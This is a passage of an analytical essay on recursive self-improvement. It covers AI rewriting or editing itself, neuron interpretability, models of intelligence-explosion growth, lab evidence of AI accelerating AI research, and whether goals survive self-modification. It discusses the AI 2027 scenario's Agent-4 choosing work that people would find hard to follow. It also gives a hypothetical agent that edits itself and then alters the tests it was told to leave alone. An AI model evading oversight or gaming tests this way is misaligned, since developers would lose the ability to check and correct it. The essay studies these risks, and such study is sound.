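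A model can call a calculator as a tool, but this takes time. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that an AI with very good interpretability could build a practically perfect calculator into the network itself. They suspect that more complicated operations also have general forms that training misses.

Calling a tool wastes computation. A model with 27 billion weights needs roughly two operations per weight for every token, so a 20-token calculator call takes about a trillion operations to do a multiplication that a processor can do in one. But if such calls make up 2% of what the model writes, removing them would save only 2% of its computation. Building the calculator into the model also has drawbacks, since Gemini 4 Argon's arithmetic circuits were bulky and made the edited model worse at ordinary text.

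The calculator example illustrates the idea well but is a poor argument for it, because the gains would have to come from operations that no tool provides, such as planning or noticing that two problems have the same structure. The evidence here is mixed. Some of the small networks that Huang and colleagues studied had probably learned only shortcuts, but Nanda and colleagues' network learned a general method for addition without help.

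### The bitter lesson

The best-known objection to designing intelligence comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but simpler methods based on search and learning overtook those programs as computers got faster. By this reasoning, an Agent-5 made of carefully designed code would eventually lose to a larger network produced by training.

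Part of Sutton's explanation wouldn't apply to Agent-4. Human expertise grows slowly, and researchers who spend time encoding it have less time for methods that benefit from more computing. When AIs do the encoding, extra computing also provides more labour for it. But Sutton also thought that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, which more labour wouldn't change, and that researchers should build systems that can discover this complexity instead of putting it in by hand.

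Some of the information a network stores has no short description. Suppose a network has learned which of 1,000 equally likely towns each of a million people was born in, and nothing else about the people helps predict the town. Each town takes about 10 bits to specify, so no program can store them all in much less than 10 million bits. Rewriting the network as code could make the lookup faster and tidier, but the code would still need the table. A large part of Agent-5's "very long" code would presumably be tables of this kind.

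Skills may be like facts in this respect. In a 2023 forum discussion, a commenter with a couple of decades of experience with neural networks gave the example of planning, which the commenter thought people do with a kind of tree search, following the consequences of possible actions. A programmer can write the search itself in a few lines, but in the commenter's view it works because of a good sense of which branches are promising, and that sense comes from large learned networks that would be hard to compress. AlphaZero similarly combines a search that people wrote with a trained network that guides it.

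The other side of that discussion drew an analogy to evolution. Steel bones would be better than ours, but evolution can't make them because no gradual path leads to steel. We shouldn't assume thinking has no equivalent of steel, they argued, when people have hardly looked for one. This is a fair point, but it is about what might exist, and the strongest example either side offered was arithmetic.

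The commenter also pointed out that a network can keep learning, whereas a fixed algorithm can't. The reply was that learning methods can be improved by design too, since people invented neural networks and gradient descent.

That reply suggests a use of understanding that *The Bitter Lesson* doesn't rule out, because an AI that knew why networks learn badly could design a better way to train them. Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire discuss a modest version of this in *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The title refers to backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. They would use knowledge of a model's internals to shape the loss landscape that gradient descent moves through. If understanding helps in this way, it will outperform today's training by improving it, and the result will be a trained successor.

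### How readable single neurons are

An AI that wanted to rewrite a large network would first have to find parts that it could understand separately. In 2023, Anthropic described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding. A single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. For example, one in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore turned to the features that sparse autoencoders find.

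Two studies challenged that view in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) showed that descriptions of a model's activity based on neurons are as sparse as those based on autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata went further with a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimated that roughly 90% have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found just 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

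Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to detect a random mixture of things started with one thing and branched out during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then learned to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron would be baffling to anyone who hadn't seen how it developed. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its design but the same size and data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in what had been its least interpretable layer were easy to interpret.

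Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Two studies from November test it. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

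Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. From a description alone, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That model could also write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In the test most relevant to rewriting, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

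While 73% may be enough for monitoring a model, replacing the neurons with code would leave a gap of 27% on each one, and the errors could add up when thousands change together. Anand's experiments with edits showed that changes that are harmless separately can do serious harm in combination.

The number of pieces a rewriter would have to deal with also matters. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied and loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that only a few neurons matter at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with the same limit on the loss. As the models in Google's Gemma 3 family get larger, the share of neurons they need for each token falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one description per second, a person would need more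 than three days without sleep to read about the 286,000 neurons behind a single token.

An AI could read them far faster, so this doesn't show that rewriting is impossible. But if large models were better mainly because they had learned more elegant algorithms, we might expect them to need fewer active parts. The count rises instead, which fits better with their having learned more things, each fairly readable. That would help an AI correct one fault in itself, but it would be less help in finding a short program underneath.

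Knowing what every neuron does also isn't the same as knowing the program they carry out together. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that the field still has no clear account of what a circuit is and where one ends. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the new results but notes that researchers began reverse-engineering networks partly to explain how they behave in situations unlike their training. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

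A model can't simply introspect and report how it works. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports that language models can put into words only a small, privileged part of their internal activity, while much more processing happens beneath it. Agent-4 has the same limitation in the story. AIs there aren't born understanding their own cognition, just as people aren't born understanding neuroscience, so they have to study themselves from outside, with tools.

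One forum commenter doubted that a network could do this at all, because representing everything in it would take a larger network. That seems wrong if the network has separable parts. An AI can study one part at a time and keep notes in files, much as a programmer can maintain software too long to memorise.

So neurons have turned out to be more readable than most researchers expected, which makes the third premise more plausible than it was when Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote. But readable parts aren't necessarily better tools than trained ones. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their apparent meaning. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

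### Thought in place of computing power

In *AI 2027*, researchers are no longer scarce. Agent-4's 300,000 copies, at 50 times human speed, do as much thinking as 15 million people, yet they make algorithmic progress only about 50 times faster, because the company doesn't have enough computing power for their experiments. Research that needs a lot of thought and few large experiments would benefit most from all this spare labour, and Kokotajlo and colleagues place interpretability in that category. (Agent-4 has a second motive, which is that people would find the work hard to follow.)

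The economic reasoning is sound, but interpretability isn't pure thought. Researchers find out what a part does by changing it and running the network, and the cost depends on how many parts they have to test together. Take the small Qwen mathematics model described at the start, with its 1.54 billion weights, and assume that each test switches something off and runs the model on 10,000 tokens:

| What to test | Number of tests | Operations |
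|---|---|---|
| Every neuron | 250,880 | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Every pair of neurons | 31 billion | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| For comparison: training on 10 trillion tokens | – | 9 × 10²² |

Testing every neuron takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train the model, but testing every pair of neurons takes about ten times the training compute. Testing every group of three or four is infeasible.

Nobody would test every pair. Arora and colleagues use gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to an output, which avoids most of the individual tests, and with a good theory, Agent-4 would know which combinations to check. Superhuman thinking might save computing power by correctly guessing which tests matter, but an AI can't know that its guesses are good without checking some of them on the full-sized network.

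Language models that design networks still gain a great deal from experiments. GPT-6 Astra's Go network became much stronger when the model could use 50 test runs to correct it. Fifty runs take very little compute compared with a training run. If that ratio held for large systems, the premise would be well supported, but a network that plays 9 by 9 Go is very different from a frontier model.

### Does interpretability research bring self-improving AI closer?

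If understanding could outperform training, safety researchers who try to understand networks might be helping to build something dangerous. The forum post *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* made this argument in 2023. Its author had taken down an earlier version after a reader warned that it could give people the idea of letting an AI examine itself, but put it back when OpenAI announced that it was using GPT-4 to interpret GPT-2's neurons.

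The post described much the same path two years before *AI 2027*. An AI with human-level abilities or better solves interpretability, writes down the algorithms its own mind uses, and replaces some or all of its network with code. It can then improve the code with "pen and paper", without the expensive training runs that many people expected to slow AI down. The author wanted laboratories to forbid AIs from looking at their own weights, and hoped for enough interpretability to detect deception but not enough for an AI to rewrite itself.

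The author listed the argument's assumptions and considered the weakest to be that the extracted algorithms would run efficiently on available hardware, since chips are already extremely good at the matrix multiplications that make up a neural network. A program full of branches and lookups might need fewer operations than the network it replaces and still run more slowly.

The commenter with decades of experience agreed that self-knowledge would give an AI one more route to self-improvement, but thought this was a minor concern and the title exaggerated it. The commenter argued that arithmetic can be turned into an efficient algorithm, but writing poems and most other cognitive activity probably can't. Their disagreement was about how much of thinking is like arithmetic in this respect, and neither could settle it.

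A few months later, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) attacked the field from the opposite side in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, arguing that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. The post was about safety, but the same reasoning would make interpretability a poor way to increase capabilities. In the comments, Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with judging new science this way, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Ngo's reply is a good defence of the research, but it is also a reason to take the dangers seriously, since the harmful uses of a breakthrough are no easier to foresee than the helpful ones.

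In the discussion of Lermen's 2025 post, one commenter argued that interpretability would suit AI workers especially well, because they struggle with conceptual breakthroughs but are good at simple, repetitive tasks. An AI could, the commenter said, go through millions of its own tiny circuits and adjust each one. Another commenter asked for evidence. They wrote that progress in AI comes from more computing power, human research and experiments, while direct modification of models has brought poor returns, and asked why that should change.

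This description was accurate in 2025, and the experiments of late 2026 have changed it only a little. Models can now raise test scores by editing weights, including their own, but most of the large gains came from removing an obstacle. In Marasini and colleagues' benchmark, gradient descent still repaired language models far better than any AI editor did.

Interpretability researchers are therefore probably not speeding up self-improving AI much now. The new work on neurons could change this by giving AI editors an easily produced and fairly reliable description of each part before they edit it, which they have mostly lacked. Someone could test whether these descriptions help by giving the editors in Marasini and colleagues' benchmark a full set of them and measuring how much closer their repairs come to those of gradient descent.

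## How fast each kind of improvement could feed on itself

A method that improves an AI only a little could still overtake ordinary training if each improvement made the next one easier to find. Self-editing, training a successor and engineering one would each compound in a different way.

| | One cycle | Length of a cycle | Main limit | How the result could help the next cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
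| **Self-editing** | A model studies its weights, changes some and tests the result | Probably minutes to hours | Edits mostly bring out abilities the network already has, and side effects add up | The edited model might be better at analysing itself |
| **Trained successor** | AI systems and people look for better methods, then train a new model | Months | Computing power, and the work that people still do | The new model does more of the research, or does it better |
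| **Engineered successor** | An AI works out algorithms, builds a system from them and checks it | Unknown, because nobody has completed one | Most abilities have no known algorithm | A readable system should be easier to redesign |

A short cycle doesn't guarantee fast progress. If a model's first edit added 6 points to a test score and every later edit added half as much as the one before, the total would never reach 12 points, even at a thousand edits a day. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) write in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. In one of their examples, a model that criticises and rewrites its own answers stops improving after a few rounds. They suspect one cause is models' incomplete access to their own workings. That can't be the whole explanation, since the 27-billion-weight model of Fan and colleagues could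 read all of its weights and still found nothing worth keeping in five of its eight sessions.

Successors trained on text that earlier models wrote are at risk of model collapse, in which each generation loses some of the variety in the original data. Training on solutions that a program has checked should reduce this risk, but only for tasks with checkable answers.

### Yudkowsky's argument for a very fast takeoff

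In 2008, Yudkowsky predicted that at some point an AI's abilities would shoot up within weeks or hours, not years or decades. His reasoning starts with older kinds of progress, in which natural selection stayed roughly the same while it built the human brain, and the brain stayed roughly the same while it built science and industry.

An AI that rewrites its own algorithms would use the improved algorithms to search for further improvements. Yudkowsky argued that such a loop should either stall quickly or accelerate explosively. Steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

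His old question about computers doing the research illustrates the explosive case. Suppose computing power doubles every 18 months and each doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If the researchers run on the computers they improve, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that 4.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into three years. The calculation leaves out the time needed to build chip factories and assumes that improvements never get harder to find.

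Yudkowsky's timescale also depended on what the AI would know and how soon it could use that knowledge. A self-rewriting AI could find a poor algorithm in its source code, replace it, and start thinking with the new one moments later. As Lermen argued, an AI working on an opaque network has to experiment with training methods instead, then wait for a new model to finish training.

This is a good reason not to expect improvement on a timescale of weeks or hours from the way companies build models now. The rest of the argument still holds, because when a new model is better at research than the last one, the system doing the improving has also improved. To tell whether that loop would slow to a stop or keep accelerating, we need to know how quickly research gets harder.

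### The growth condition

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a loop in which AI does all the research and improves only software, while the supply of chips stays fixed. Software quality means roughly how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Whether the loop accelerates depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.

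For r = 1.2, that is 1.78 times as much. But the doubled quality also doubles the research done per month, for instance because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last one, or 0.89 times for r = 1.2. If r is 0.8, it takes 1.19 times as long, and the loop slows down. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes six months:

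| r | Time per doubling, relative to the one before | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | 148 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 38 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 8 days | 20 months |

Ten doublings are a thousandfold improvement. With r above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. Genewein and colleagues explain that such growth would in theory become infinite in a finite time. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, it would do so after about 55 months. They expect real growth to level off into an S-curve long before then, but nobody knows at what point.

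The condition supports Yudkowsky's claim that an exact balance is unlikely, since nothing forces r to be 1. But he draws too sharp a contrast between petering out and exploding. At r = 1.2, the second doubling takes only about 20 days less than the first, so an explosive loop could look like steady progress for a year or more. His series of 18, 9 and 4.5 months is the extreme case in which r is infinite.

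Nobody has measured r for a loop without people in it, so estimates have to rely on how much algorithms improved as the number of human researchers grew. r could also change as the software improves, and it has to fall eventually if there is any limit to how good software can get.

### What limited computing power does to the loop

Twice as many AI researchers won't necessarily do twice as much research, because they also need computing power for experiments. A simple way to include this is the Cobb-Douglas formula from economics:

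research per month = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters. If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling software quality multiplies research by 2^a instead of 2, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. With a = 0.5 and r = 1.2, that is 1.26 times as long, so the loop slows down, whereas it would speed up if a were 1. With a = 0.5, r would have to be above 2 for the loop to speed up.

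This could be too pessimistic, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. But experiments on small models don't always show what works on large ones. Anthropic gave Claude-powered agents the open AI safety problem of getting a weak model to reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. Their method then failed to transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

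The formula could also be too optimistic, since it implies that enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. If half of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, infinitely fast researchers would only double its pace. Human work can limit the pace in the same way. If people do 5% of the work and AI does everything else instantly, the project can go at most 20 times as fast. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

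An AI that edited itself or engineered its successor would avoid long training runs. If it understood networks well enough, it would also need fewer experiments, so *a* would be closer to 1. This is the best reason to think improvement through understanding could compound faster than improvement through training. This argument assumes more understanding than today's editors have, since they find most useful edits by testing many candidates.

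Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on computing power by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Multiplied together, these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year. AI researchers act most directly on the efficiency of algorithms. Because cheaper computing and higher spending also drive progress, AI could keep improving very fast even if the loop in which AI improves AI were weak, so rapid progress alone is not evidence that the loop is strong.

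### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's figures show that each new Claude model has been better at parts of research than the last. The company regularly tests how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small model. Claude made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

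Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The rise suggests that models got better at choosing next steps, but Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

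The resulting speedup at Anthropic is harder to estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI.

Critics have questioned such polls. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the exact question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

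The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

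Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

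METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old pace. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding would be important for the growth condition, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out.

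In a public report in August, Anthropic gave its own, lower estimate of a large speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

### From a doubled pace to faster researchers

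If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Researchers often measure progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in effective compute between two models as how many times more computing power the older algorithms would need to match the newer model.

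Suppose training compute grows fourfold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, in line with Genewein and colleagues' figures for the past decade. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. Doubling that pace would mean two years' growth in one, or a factor of 144. If training compute still grew only fourfold, algorithms would have to become 36 times as efficient in that year, which would take about 3.3 years at the old pace.

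By similar reasoning, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. With a = 0.5 in the Cobb-Douglas formula and no extra computing power for experiments, that speedup requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra's final estimate is about 10 times as much labour, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about 12 times.

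The match between these two numbers is weaker support than it seems, because METR's doubts about staff surveys also apply to these reports and a = 0.5 is an assumption. With a = 0.7, the same improvement in algorithms would need only about 3 to 5 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Still, the calculation explains how staff could feel several times as productive while the company's models improve only twice as fast.

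Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's public figures don't show whether it compounds. They give the average pace before and since October 2025, and a pace that rose once and then stayed constant could produce the same two averages as one that is still rising. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could even see a single jump with no lasting change in pace. Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out, but they cover too short a period to show several rounds of acceleration.

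### Evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, on their own, an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents' abilities are uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for running models.

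Suppose all tasks take people equally long and a task completed by an agent takes them no time. If agents completed 23% of tasks, people would have to do the other 77%, and research would go 1.3 times as fast as without agents. At 46%, it would go 1.85 times as fast. If the rate doubled again, to 92%, it would go 12.5 times as fast. This calculation is much too simple, since people choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results. But it shows why early measurements could underestimate a loop that is close to running without people.

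In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The company's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

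In an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements could both be true if ideas are getting harder to find and AI's help is just enough to keep the index rising at its old rate. The October finding should count for more, though, because it rests on an index and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure.

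Anthropic and Google DeepMind may also differ in how much of their research AI can do, or in how well their indexes capture progress.

### Does an improved improver do better?

None of the company figures come from a controlled test, because a company changes its models, staff and computers at the same time and can't rerun the year without AI. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sets out two things a test of recursion would have to establish. First, what a system has kept from earlier improvements must make its next revision better. Second, the part that makes the revisions must use what it has gained to help produce its own next improvement. The paper reviews experiments with robots and finds none that isolates a gain from recursion. It proposes an experiment with two rounds of improvement to look for such a gain.

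The closest controlled test so far is *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents rewrite their own scaffolds. In the new version, each agent is a program with one part that does the task and another, the improver, that rewrites both parts. The language model's weights stay fixed, so any improvement comes from changes to the program.

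The agents first spent 100 rounds predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. Their final median score on unseen papers was 0.710, compared with 0 when the original improver made all the changes.

Zhang and colleagues then moved the agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. This time they froze the improvers, gave each one 50 rounds, and measured how good a grader it could produce. The best graders had a median score of 0 when produced by the original improver and 0.630 when produced by improvers from the earlier runs. To find out which part of the agents was responsible, they also moved each part separately. Moving only the improver gave a score of 0.620, and moving only the part that does the task gave 0.100.

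This is good evidence that the agents had become better at improving agents in general. Among other things, they had written a tool for comparing scores across rounds and a memory for notes on what had worked. But the score of 0 makes the original improver look worse than it was. The initial grader scored 0 because it didn't answer in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning to use that format.

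Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the advantage would keep growing by letting the agents rewrite their improvers for 200 rounds as they worked on the grading job. Agents that started with the earlier experience reached 0.640, and agents that started from scratch reached 0.610. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The experience seems to have given the agents a head start that nearly disappeared over time.

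Zhang and colleagues point out that gains are harder to make at higher scores, which could hide a real advantage, but a loop with diminishing returns would look the same. They accept that they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement. Their agents also couldn't change the language model, the tests, or the rule for choosing which agents to develop further.

Nobody has run a comparable test of self-editing with a capable editor. Ling and colleagues' loop did about as well with a frozen editor as with an edited one, and Fan and colleagues' edited model was never used as the editor. For an engineered successor, there is no first cycle to measure, so any value of r would be a guess.

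Only the trained-successor loop has measurements of faster AI development, and most of the evidence that AI caused the speedup at Anthropic is secret. The measurements show that development has become faster, but not that it speeds up further with each new model. For self-editing and engineered successors, the case for compounding still rests on argument alone. A company could measure compounding in the trained-successor loop by giving several generations of its models the same research problems, computing power and amount of human help, then comparing how much each generation improves the next model.

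## Whether goals and human oversight survive each kind of change

An AI that becomes a better researcher may not keep its original goals. Lermen argued that an AI rewriting itself might preserve its preferences more easily because it would probably understand how it encodes them, whereas AIs that build successors would face the alignment problem again with every generation. According to the forum post on easy and hard RSI, there is no danger of misalignment when an AI modifies itself, because it creates no successor.

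This claim assumes that the AI knows how its weights encode its goals, that edits improving its abilities leave those goals unchanged, and that every successive version keeps them. Even if all three assumptions hold, people benefit only if the original goals were good, because an AI that perfectly preserves a bad goal has solved its own alignment problem but not its developers'. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined but not necessarily kinder.

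### Finding a goal in the weights

In formal models, an agent's goal is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Such an agent could find that rule in its code and copy it. Language models have no such rule in their code. Training gives them many habits, such as finishing tasks, following instructions and pleasing the user, and these can conflict.

Suppose a programming agent can't get its code to pass a test. Its tendency to finish the job has a strength of 1.0, and its tendency to obey an instruction not to alter the tests has a strength of 1.1, so it leaves the test alone. The agent then edits itself to be more persistent on hard problems, which raises the first strength to 1.2, and now it alters the test. The edit changed what the agent does when the two tendencies conflict, even though it didn't touch anything an engineer would have labelled a goal.

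Today's AI models are poor at locating such tendencies in weights. GPT-6 Astra couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two models was sycophantic, and Qwen3.5-0.8B gave the price of a chair as the reason for one of its own edits. Qwen3.5-27B did find a damaged matrix, but the damage consisted of huge numbers, and a goal is unlikely to be that easy to spot.

Yampolskiy points out that an AI capable of complete self-analysis may lose that ability as it improves, because understanding a more complex system may take exponentially more intelligence. The premise that the AI understands itself would therefore have to hold again after every edit.

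### Side effects of edits for ability

A capable agent has a motive to protect its goals. If it wants to cure a disease, it should expect fewer cures from a future self that no longer cares about them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* supports this for a perfectly rational agent that judges the future by its present utility function. But *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that when an agent optimises imperfectly, self-modification can make its performance deteriorate exponentially and can gradually misalign it even if it started out aligned. Such an agent will sometimes choose a bad modification, and the modified agent then chooses the next one.

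An AI's motive to preserve its goals is also useless if the AI doesn't notice that a goal has changed. Ling and colleagues tested their self-edited models on mathematics and warn that self-editing could introduce behaviours that a mathematics benchmark doesn't measure. Many of their best edits changed how quickly the first layer forgets earlier text. A score on short mathematics problems can't show whether such a model still follows an instruction from the beginning of a long conversation.

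The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how fine-tuning can make a model more capable but less reliable at refusing dangerous requests or protecting private information. It concludes that ability and safety need separate tests. Those tests also need to cover edits in combination, because Anand's edits did most of their harm that way. Small risks also add up over many edits. If each of 1,000 edits had an independent 0.1% chance of damaging a goal, the goal would have only about a 37% chance of surviving them all.

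### Continuity and inheritance

The third premise fails because fine-tuning preserves the chain of versions, yet developers use it to change how a model behaves. Hao and Ho used only short dialogues to change what their models identified as themselves.

Traits can also pass to a successor that doesn't inherit its predecessor's weights. Gong and colleagues discuss "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up a trait from another model's text that doesn't visibly express it. Developers who train a new model on an old one's output may therefore pass on tendencies they never noticed. They can also reuse the old model's training data and safety tests, so they don't have to start alignment entirely from scratch.

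Self-editing has an advantage in preserving goals. A small edit leaves most of a model's behaviour unchanged, so its goals tend to survive, whereas a successor trained from random weights has no goals until training creates them. This advantage shrinks as the edits become larger and more numerous.

An AI that engineers its successor would have to put goals into it deliberately. *Embedded Agency* treats this as a problem of "robust delegation", which is hard if the agent can't write out what it wants. An AI made of conflicting habits would have this difficulty, much as the people who built it do.

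### The Gödel machine

Theorists have asked whether an agent could prove that a change serves its goals before making it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that would do this. One part of the program acts in the world, and another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function. This could be the total reward it expects from now until the end of its life at time T:

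u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The program tries out possible rewrites and possible proofs until it finds a proof that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the present program)

It carries out the rewrite only then, and the rewrite may replace any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs. A rewrite must also be better than keeping the present program and possibly finding a better rewrite later.

The machine may change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. This is a formal version of the goal-preservation argument. The argument works for this machine because the axioms state its goal and describe all its code, but nobody can write such axioms for the goals of a trained network.

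The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and limited computing time keeps the machine from finding many other proofs.

The machine also preserves its goal exactly as written, whether or not that is what its designers meant. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the highest reward comes from repeating a single action forever, as fast as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, which would remove its intelligence but leave its goal intact.

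### The Löbian obstacle

An agent can't check every decision of a smarter successor in advance, because predicting those decisions in detail would require it to be as smart as the successor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle. The agent therefore needs some general reason to trust how the successor thinks.

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that logic itself gets in the way. Suppose an agent takes an action only if a formal system T proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It would like to reason that the successor will do b only if T proves that b is safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that b will therefore be safe. If □P means "T proves P", the middle step requires T to prove

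□P → P

for every statement P of the form "b is safe". But Löb's theorem, named after the logician Martin Löb, says that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P itself. So T would prove that every possible action is safe, including the disastrous ones. If T proved □P → P for all statements whatsoever, it would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system can't do that.

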